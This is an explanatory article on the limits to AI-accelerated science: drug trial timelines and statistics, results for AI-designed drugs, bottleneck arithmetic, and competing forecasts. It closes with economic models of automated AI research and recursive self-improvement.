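The table's averages for the first four stages come from Steven Paul and colleagues (2010), and those for the other four come from the industry group BIO (2021).

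| Stage | Average time | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|
| Find a molecule that acts on the target | 1 year | 80% |
| Turn it into a promising series of molecules | 1.5 years | 75% |
| Choose and improve the best one | 2 years | 85% |
| Test it in animals | 1 year | 69% |
| Phase I: safety and dose in a small group of people | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II: first evidence that it works in patients | 3.6 years | 29% |
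| Phase III: large comparisons with a placebo or existing treatment | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review by regulators | 1.3 years | 91% |

The times add up to about 16 years, slightly more than the 10 to 15 years that Buntz calls typical. Multiplying the last four percentages shows that about 8% of the drugs that enter Phase I win approval. About 3% of projects that start from a target lead to an approved drug.

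AI has sped up the stages in the first few rows the most. It can also speed up paperwork. Buntz reports that the drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the time for writing clinical study documents from over 10 weeks to 10 minutes. But about two-thirds of the 16 years come after the first person takes the drug.

### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

Companies use the term "AI-designed" loosely. These three drugs show the range.

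| Drug and company | What the computer did | Disease | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Physical simulations, with some machine learning, helped chemists choose the molecule | Psoriasis | Beat a placebo in two Phase III trials, as Takeda announced in December 2025 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | AI suggested the target and designed the molecule | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs | Encouraging Phase IIa trial in 71 patients, published in June 2025 |
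| REC-994 (Recursion) | Machine learning on images of cells picked out an existing compound | Cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease of blood vessels in the brain | Safe in Phase II, but longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit, and Recursion dropped it in 2025 |

Zasocitinib has the strongest results but the weakest claim to being called AI-discovered, because its developers relied heavily on physics-based simulation. Rentosertib is a better test of what AI can do by itself. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from choosing the target to a molecule ready for animal safety tests, well under the usual time. People first received the drug in late 2021, and the Phase IIa results appeared three and a half years later.

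In that trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so the uncertainty is large, with 95% confidence intervals of 11 to 186 millilitres for the highest dose and −116 to 76 for the placebo. Better lung function also does not necessarily mean longer survival, and 12 weeks is a short time in a disease that patients often live with for years.

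Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that, by the end of 2023, 21 of 24 such drugs had succeeded in Phase I, much better than the usual rate, but only 4 of 10 in Phase II. With only ten drugs, the true Phase II success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The pattern would make sense if AI were good at designing safe, drug-like molecules but not much better than people at knowing which targets matter in a disease.

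More evidence is coming from Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off that uses an updated version of AlphaFold 3. It has 17 candidate molecules in development, according to Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*.

### Why a survival trial needs about 630 deaths

Suppose a new drug cuts the death rate by 20%. Researchers randomly assign equal numbers of patients to the drug or a placebo and count the deaths in each group. They want 80% power, meaning the trial should detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. They use the usual 5% significance level, so a drug with no effect would produce a significant difference one time in 20.

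If there are 630 deaths and the drug does nothing, about 315 should occur in each of the two groups. If the drug cuts the death rate by 20%, the split should be about 280 to 350, a difference of 70. The standard deviation of the difference due to chance is about √630, or 25, so the expected difference is 2.8 standard deviations. The significance test requires 1.96 standard deviations, and the remaining 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of success.

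In general, the number of deaths needed is

*D* = 4 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln *h*)²,

where *h* is the death rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. For *h* = 0.8, *D* is about 630.

| Cut in the death rate | Deaths needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2,800 |
| 20% | 630 |
| 30% | 250 |
| 50% | 65 |

Reasoning can't make these deaths happen sooner. A better analysis can get somewhat more information from each one, for example by accounting for the patients' ages and how ill they were at the start, but it can't replace them.

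The formula sets a minimum number of deaths, not a minimum time. If patients without the drug die at a rate of 10% a year, a trial with 3,800 patients reaches 630 deaths in about two years. A trial with 84,000 patients would take a month, if they all enrolled at once and the drug worked immediately. Choosing patients at higher risk also lets a trial reach the required number sooner, and AI might be good at identifying them.

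The RECOVERY trial in Britain shows how quickly a drug can be tested in patients. In 2020, it compared the steroid dexamethasone with usual care in over 6,400 patients in hospital with Covid-19. About a quarter of those given usual care died within 28 days. Within about three months, the trial showed that the drug cut deaths by about a sixth. It was fast because the disease was common and killed quickly, and because hospitals across the country took part in one simple trial. Testing a drug for a slow or rare disease usually takes longer.

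### Ways to shorten the path

Trials can save time by measuring a surrogate endpoint, which is something that changes earlier than survival, such as tumour size or the amount of virus in the blood. Every patient provides a reading, whereas in a survival trial most of the information comes from those who die. If a drug shifts the reading by half a standard deviation, about 63 patients per group are enough for the same power. Regulators have approved HIV drugs for decades based on how much they reduce the virus in the blood, and this has worked well.

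A surrogate can also be misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with many irregular beats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested two of these drugs against a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. An AI system trained on the earlier records would have found the same correlation as the doctors. Researchers need trials that measure both the surrogate and survival to learn whether changing one changes the other, so finding the first good surrogate for a disease usually takes years of trials.

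Simulation can replace some tests when the underlying biology is simple enough and well measured. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a computer model of type 1 diabetes in place of animal tests for automatic insulin systems. The model tracks sugar and insulin through the body, and its developers had detailed measurements from people. Most diseases have no model of comparable quality, and current computer models of cells are still poor at predicting what happens when two genes change at once. Even with the diabetes model, the insulin systems still needed trials in patients.

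Better drug candidates may help the most. To show that a drug works, a trial needs about a tenth as many deaths if the drug halves the death rate as it does if the drug cuts the rate by 20%. Fewer failures would also help, since for each drug that is approved, about a dozen others that will never reach the market currently compete for money and patients. In 2024, Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to approval if human genetics linked the target to the disease. This evidence comes from existing data, so better reasoning can make better use of it.

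AI can also find new uses for existing drugs. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers used Co-Scientist, a Google system that generates and ranks hypotheses, to pick vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, as a possible treatment for liver fibrosis. In miniature livers grown in the laboratory, the drug reduced one disease-related change in how cells package their DNA by 91%. Researchers already know much about its safety in people, which could shorten the early trials. It is still unknown whether vorinostat helps patients with fibrosis, and most drugs that show promise in laboratory tissue fail to help patients.

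### More hypotheses than anyone can test

If AI speeds up thinking more than testing, untested ideas should pile up. In the report *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech looked for signs of this. They combined about 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of over 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain.

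The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they spent on more research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

Scientists spend part of the time AI saves them checking its output. Hall reports that, among the scientists who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of it on checking and 46% spend more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking keeps a little over five. Mihai Codreanu, the report's co-leader, points out in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that in much of biology, checking a prediction means doing the experiment.

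The scientists reported these figures themselves, and nobody timed their work. Hall notes that the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Google also sells the kind of tools it was studying, though the findings about backlogs do little to promote them. A growing backlog also doesn't show that discovery has slowed, because a laboratory can test more ideas than before and still fall further behind.

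A longer backlog helps only if someone can tell which ideas are good, and Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not assess the quality of the hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month and 5% of its ideas are right. It averages one discovery every two months, whether it has 20 ideas waiting or 2,000. If AI can rank the ideas so that 20% of those at the top are right, the same laboratory averages two discoveries a month.

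DeBardeleben argues that this choice should take into account how plausible an idea is, what it costs to test and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. In Google's biomedical tests of Co-Scientist, experts still chose which ideas to test in the laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

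Infobae describes a case in which the results from Co-Scientist, an AI system, depended on the time and money available for the research. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked it for ways to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. She and a colleague first spent almost an hour correcting it, because it had mistaken the drug's target, clusters of proteins, for the drug itself. Overnight it read over 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one, which neither researcher had considered. Weeks later, Pertl repeated the request but limited it to the time and budget of a doctoral project, and the system found no viable hypothesis.

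Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* notes that Co-Scientist and a similar system, Robin, did in hours the reading and analysis that usually take a research team weeks or months. Good predictions don't necessarily reduce the demand for experiments. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* reports that biologists kept adding measured protein structures to the public archive at the same rate after AlphaFold 2 came out.

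### The disputed enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the company's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. A similar pattern had led biologists to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind today's main gene-editing tools.

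Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not published their findings but had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his concern that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that the company used his work.

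Even if Anthropic is right, much of the discovery depended on earlier laboratory work. Other scientists had collected microbes and viruses from the sea, the soil and elsewhere and sequenced their DNA. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had identified the reverse transcriptase, and claims only to have recognised the pattern beside it and what it might mean. The RNA evidence also came from an existing experiment. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says his group found the associated RNA molecules over a year earlier, in the same 2022 data that Anthropic says its AI located by itself.

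If Claude did find the pattern independently, it did in a day an analysis that Anthropic says would take an experienced scientist weeks to months. That would be impressive even though Mestre found it first. Outsiders can't yet tell whether Claude found it independently, partly because Anthropic has not published the exact prompts. A good test would be to repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first shared his results with Claude.

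Nobody has shown what the system does in a living virus or whether it can edit genes. Anthropic's scientists have begun laboratory experiments, and the company has opened a biology laboratory near San Francisco. It is also studying whether AI can run the lab's robots with little human help.

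## How the limits enter forecasts of AI-driven science

Forecasters disagree widely about how much AI will speed up science, but they mostly agree that experiments take time. They differ over how much of the work has to wait for experiments and whether AI can shorten them or make them unnecessary.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose AI makes a share *s* of the work in a project go *k* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The project then takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* of its old time, so the whole speeds up by

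1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a calculation they can share. If *s* is 0.8, the project can get at most five times faster, however large *k* is.

The result changes if AI also affects the slow part. Take a project with 80 days of computer work and 20 days in the laboratory:

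| What AI does | Computer work | Laboratory work | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes computer work 10 times faster | 8 days | 20 days | 3.6 |
| Makes computer work instant | 0 days | 20 days | 5 |
| Makes computer work 10 times faster and halves the laboratory time | 8 days | 10 days | 5.6 |
| Makes computer work 10 times faster and three-quarters of the laboratory tests unnecessary | 8 days | 5 days | 7.7 |
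| Makes computer work instant and three-quarters of the laboratory tests unnecessary | 0 days | 5 days | 20 |

AI can also add work. If people spend ten more days checking the AI's output in the first project in the table, the speed-up falls from 3.6 to 2.6.

The formula describes one project from start to finish. Running more projects at once produces more results per year, but the first result arrives no sooner. For the average drug, about 10.5 of the 16 years of development come after the first person takes it. If AI eliminated all the earlier work, each drug would be developed only 1.5 times as fast, however many drugs companies developed at once.

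### What would more intelligence buy?

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, approaches the question as an economist would. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei suggests asking the same about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a particular task, and how soon? He calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence" and lists five factors that can keep them low:

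- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead.
- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
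- **Physical laws.** For example, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei expects these factors to hold AI back most at first. Later, AI may find ways around some of them, for example by replacing an experiment on animals with one on cells.

His forecast starts when "powerful AI" arrives. He uses the term to mean millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person and can direct laboratory work. He guesses that biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. By the formula above, a tenfold speed-up requires that at most a tenth of the work continue at its old pace.

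Amodei is optimistic mainly because he thinks perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. Many of these discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. He doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because experiments and new equipment have to go through a certain number of rounds.

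The CRISPR example is ambiguous because a cleverer biologist in 1990 would have lacked much of the evidence gathered over those 25 years. Biologists sequenced many more bacteria and viruses, which is how they noticed that CRISPR contains pieces of viral DNA, and they did experiments to find out what CRISPR was for.

The forecast also depends on much faster trials. At today's average durations, a drug that entered trials on the day powerful AI arrived would win approval just after Amodei's ten-year period ended. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 in nine months, and for treatments that work very well, he thinks a pace of about a year per drug is realistic. He is right that larger effects can be detected with fewer participants, but a short trial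 can't show what a drug does over five years.

The writer Kevin Kelly (2017) calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". He argues that nobody could learn how cells age just by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He thinks simulations don't solve the problem either, because they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, and researchers have to test them against real processes that can't be sped up.

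Kelly overstates the case. Einstein completed general relativity using observations that had already been published, so better thinking can sometimes get a lot from old data. A simulation of the planets runs much faster than the planets move, includes everything needed to predict an eclipse, and can be tested against old records. Kelly's point about simulations applies much better to cells, because biologists don't yet know which details a simulation can safely leave out.

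Kelly also claims that superhuman AI is a myth, which CITP Blog's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* disputes. But his argument about experiments does not depend on that claim, and he accepts that AI will significantly speed up discovery.

The economist Noah Smith is more optimistic, arguing on his blog, Noahpinion, that AI removes the limit on the number of researchers, reads the whole literature and will "basically eliminate the theory bottleneck". But he also writes that theory is usually the short part of the cycle of theory and experiment, and that Watson and Crick took about a year to work out the structure of DNA once they had the data. If theory takes a small share of the total time, doing it instantly saves little time. His argument is stronger where AI makes it possible to study questions that nobody had time for.

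### How much can better choices save?

AI can also speed up science without shortening any experiment, by choosing experiments that are more likely to succeed. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, calculates how much time this could save. An agent chooses hypotheses to test from a pool in which a fraction *r* would bring progress. With probability β, which stands for its intelligence, it picks the best one, and otherwise it picks at random. Each test therefore brings progress with probability

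β + (1 − β) · *r*.

All tests take the same time, whoever chooses them. An agent with β = 0.9 has the following advantage over one with β = 0.1:

| Share of hypotheses that would bring progress | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3 |
| Almost none | 9 |

The speed-up cannot exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9. It is largest when nearly all hypotheses are dead ends, but then the less intelligent agent is very slow, and the more intelligent one still has to wait for each test it needs. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose perfectly took 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, as in software, and 902 when each test lasted a hundred times longer, as in a laboratory.

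The cap of 9 depends on the values chosen for β, and nobody has measured β for human scientists. If theirs were 0.001, a perfect agent could be up to 1,000 times faster. The simulated agent also runs one test at a time, while real laboratories run many at once and can sometimes settle several hypotheses with one experiment. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone and the reuse of earlier results. The more secure conclusion is that a project takes at least as long as its longest chain of tests in which each needs the result of the one before.

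DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, assumes that AI has become better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work done on a computer. He leaves aside whether or when this will happen. In what he calls a "scarcity inversion", reasoning becomes plentiful, and the limits become choosing which questions to pursue, getting access to the physical world, establishing what the evidence supports, and having institutions that can take responsibility for decisions.

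His example is a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut the list to 40. The programme can afford to make six, and only two fit into the measuring instrument's schedule.

DeBardeleben himself raises the obvious objection that choosing questions and judging evidence both involve reasoning, so AI should make them less scarce too. He answers that reasoning can't supply a measurement nobody has made, or the authority of an accountable institution. This is a good answer for physical access and institutional decisions, but it is less convincing for the choice of questions. Choosing them might remain difficult, but the ability to do it would no longer be scarce in the same way if AI became better at it than people.

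### From a discovery to its use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects on society to take decades. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that invention, innovation and diffusion each have their own speed limits. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, building a new language model is invention, turning it into a tool for legal research is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

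In slides for a talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan points to a big gap between models and products, since tests of a model do not show whether a product built on it is useful. Similarly, factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to reorganise their buildings and work to suit the motors. Invention can also be slow when a system has to learn from real-world use. A self-driving car, for example, can gain experience only as fast as its developers can safely put it on the road.

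These limits matter less for forecasts of discoveries than for forecasts of their benefits. A laboratory can discover a material years before any factory uses it. Amodei argues that medicine is an exception, because doctors and patients generally use new drugs once they are approved.

### Where the forecasts disagree

| Forecaster | Assumption about AI | What remains slow | Expected pace |
|---|---|---|---|
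| Kelly | Much more intelligent than people | Experiments and building instruments | Significantly faster discovery, but nothing instant |
| Amodei | Millions of copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner | Five factors, including experiments and human rules | 50–100 years of biology in 5–10 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Gradually improving | Products, adoption and institutions | Decades for effects on society |
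| DeBardeleben | Better than people at nearly all computer work | Choice of questions, physical access, validation and accountable decisions | No figure |
| Luuk | Superintelligent | Physical tests | Months to years for a major breakthrough |

Some of these differences are only in emphasis. Luuk and Amodei both reject a transformation within days or weeks. Kelly stresses that experiments rule out instant progress, and Amodei stresses that progress could still be dramatic, but these points are compatible. Narayanan and Kapoor measure the time until people feel the effects, which can be much longer than the time until a discovery.

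Forecasters also disagree about facts. Amodei thinks someone clever enough could make many major discoveries by connecting what biologists already know, while Kelly thinks most require more data. Historians could partly settle this by checking how long the necessary evidence had existed before past discoveries. Amodei also expects that trials of very effective drugs could take about a year, and regulators and drug companies will eventually show whether he was right.

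Forecasters also disagree about how far AI itself will improve. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best people for 5 to 10 years. Amodei does expect AI to help build better AI, but he thinks other factors will limit what the extra intelligence achieves. His view is plausible if experiments are already the main delay, but less convincing if a much smarter system could replace them with something quicker.

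### How economists model the problem

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total output by at most 0.9% over ten years. He left out any effect of AI on how science works because he thought large changes of that kind unlikely within the decade, yet people sometimes cite his estimate as evidence against fast scientific progress.

Other economists use "weak links" models, in which tasks can't easily replace one another and the slowest limit total output. In a chapter also called *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) cite two results of this kind. Charles Jones calculates that infinite automation of all cognitive labour, about a third of the American economy, would raise output by only 50%, which matches the speed-up formula for *s* = 1/3. In a more detailed model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, automation raises output, compared with steady growth,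 by only 4% after 20 years and 19% after 40.

Such results depend heavily on how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with a number called the elasticity of substitution. If AI multiplies the amount of work done on 80% of tasks, by share of cost, total output rises as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times as much | 1,000 times as much |
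|---|---|---|
| 0: no replacement is possible | 1 | 1 |
| ½: the speed-up formula | 3.6 | 5 |
| 1: output grows as *k*^*s* | 6.3 | 250 |

In the last row, progress has no upper limit, even though a fifth of the work never speeds up. The elasticity may also differ from step to step. For example, calculations can replace many failed attempts to make a material, but they can't replace the final measurement, which requires a real sample.

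Agrawal and his colleagues model science as a search through combinations. There are about 160,000 ways to choose 3 ingredients out of 100, and 17 trillion ways to choose 10. A model trained on past results can predict which combinations are worth trying. They divide research into generating questions, ideas and designs, and then testing, and multiply the productivities of the four stages:

ω = α · β · γ · δ.

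In the product formula, doubling any one factor doubles scientific productivity ω, with no ceiling. This differs from the weak-links result because a better design stage makes each test more valuable. But if one design in 20 works now, the gain from better designs stops at 20-fold, when every design works, so the formula can't hold indefinitely for that stage.

They also assume that human judgement will remain hard for AI to match for about a decade, especially where data are scarce. This is a premise of their model, so the model can't be evidence for it.

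### AI research as the test case

Many of these forecasts depend on AI research itself. If AI systems could quickly develop much better AI systems, assumptions about what AI can do in biology or physics might soon be out of date. Kelly thinks that reasoning alone can't achieve this either, because inventing new kinds of minds takes experiments, data and trial and error. But these experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow. Luuk makes an exception for such work because the tests can be fast and run in parallel.

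In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that AI systems can already do much of AI research. He writes that many jobs in the field break down into tasks of a few hours, and that leading models have gone from completing tasks that take a person about 30 seconds in 2022 to tasks that take about 12 hours in 2026. Such figures usually refer to tasks that a model completes about half the time. A project made up of ten tasks at that limit would almost certainly fail somewhere, so a person or another program would have to find and fix the mistakes.

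OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agent time for every human workday, and running a record number of experiments per active experimenter. DeBardeleben notes that these measurements are preliminary, that more computing power may partly explain the increase in experiments, and that more activity does not necessarily mean more scientific progress. An agent may also achieve much more or much less in a workday than a person does.

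Anthropic says that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it released a preview of its programming tool, Claude Code. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI), reports that code output per person had risen eightfold by 2026. Suppose this means that programming goes eight times faster, and that it used to fill half of a researcher's time. The speed-up formula then implies that research as a whole would go 1.8 times faster. The true figure could be lower if much of the new code is of little value, or higher if AI also helps with the other half of the work. Both companies measured themselves and sell the systems they were measuring.

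### Computing power as a limit

To test a new training method, researchers usually have to train a model with it, and large models need thousands of expensive chips. If a company has enough chips for 100 of these experiments a month, a million AI researchers can't run more than 100. They can choose better experiments or try ideas on smaller models first, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Better algorithms also help because they get the same result from less computation.

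*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses data from four leading AI companies to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. They can do so easily under one of the paper's two models, but hardly at all under the other, which accounts for frontier experiments getting larger as AI models grow. With data from so few companies and years, nobody can yet say which result is right.

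### Does the feedback sustain itself?

*Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a post from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, introduces a paper by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists that works through simple models of how AI may speed up AI research. According to the post, conflicting definitions of recursive self-improvement have caused a lot of confusion. A loose definition includes any use of AI to help with AI research, while a stricter one requires progress to keep accelerating even without more chips or people.

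The difference is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose AI does all the research, each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the amount of research, and the first doubling takes 12 months. What happens next depends on how much harder each doubling is than the last:

| Research needed for the next doubling | Time for successive doublings |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8 months, … |
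| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12 months, … |
| 3 times as much | 12, 18, 27 months, … |

In the first row, the feedback sustains itself, and the times never add up to more than 48 months, however many doublings there are. In the last row, AI still does all the research, but progress slows.

A shortage of computing power can make the first case resemble the last. Suppose that, with the same chips, twice as many AI researchers achieve only 1.4 times as much. Even if each doubling needs just 1.5 times as much research as the one before, successive doublings take 12, 12.9 and 13.8 months. So evidence that AI writes most of a company's code, or does most of its research, is not enough to tell whether progress will accelerate. That also depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find and how much research needs additional chips.

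Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add a second kind of feedback, in which better technology raises economic output and some of that output pays for more research. In their simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, AI takes over all software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

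No real economy can grow infinitely, so something the model leaves out would have to stop it. The result differs greatly from Jones and Tonetti's 4% after 20 years. Both models allow for bottlenecks, and their forecasts depend heavily on how quickly automation reaches the tasks that cause them. In AI research, one such task is making more chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build.
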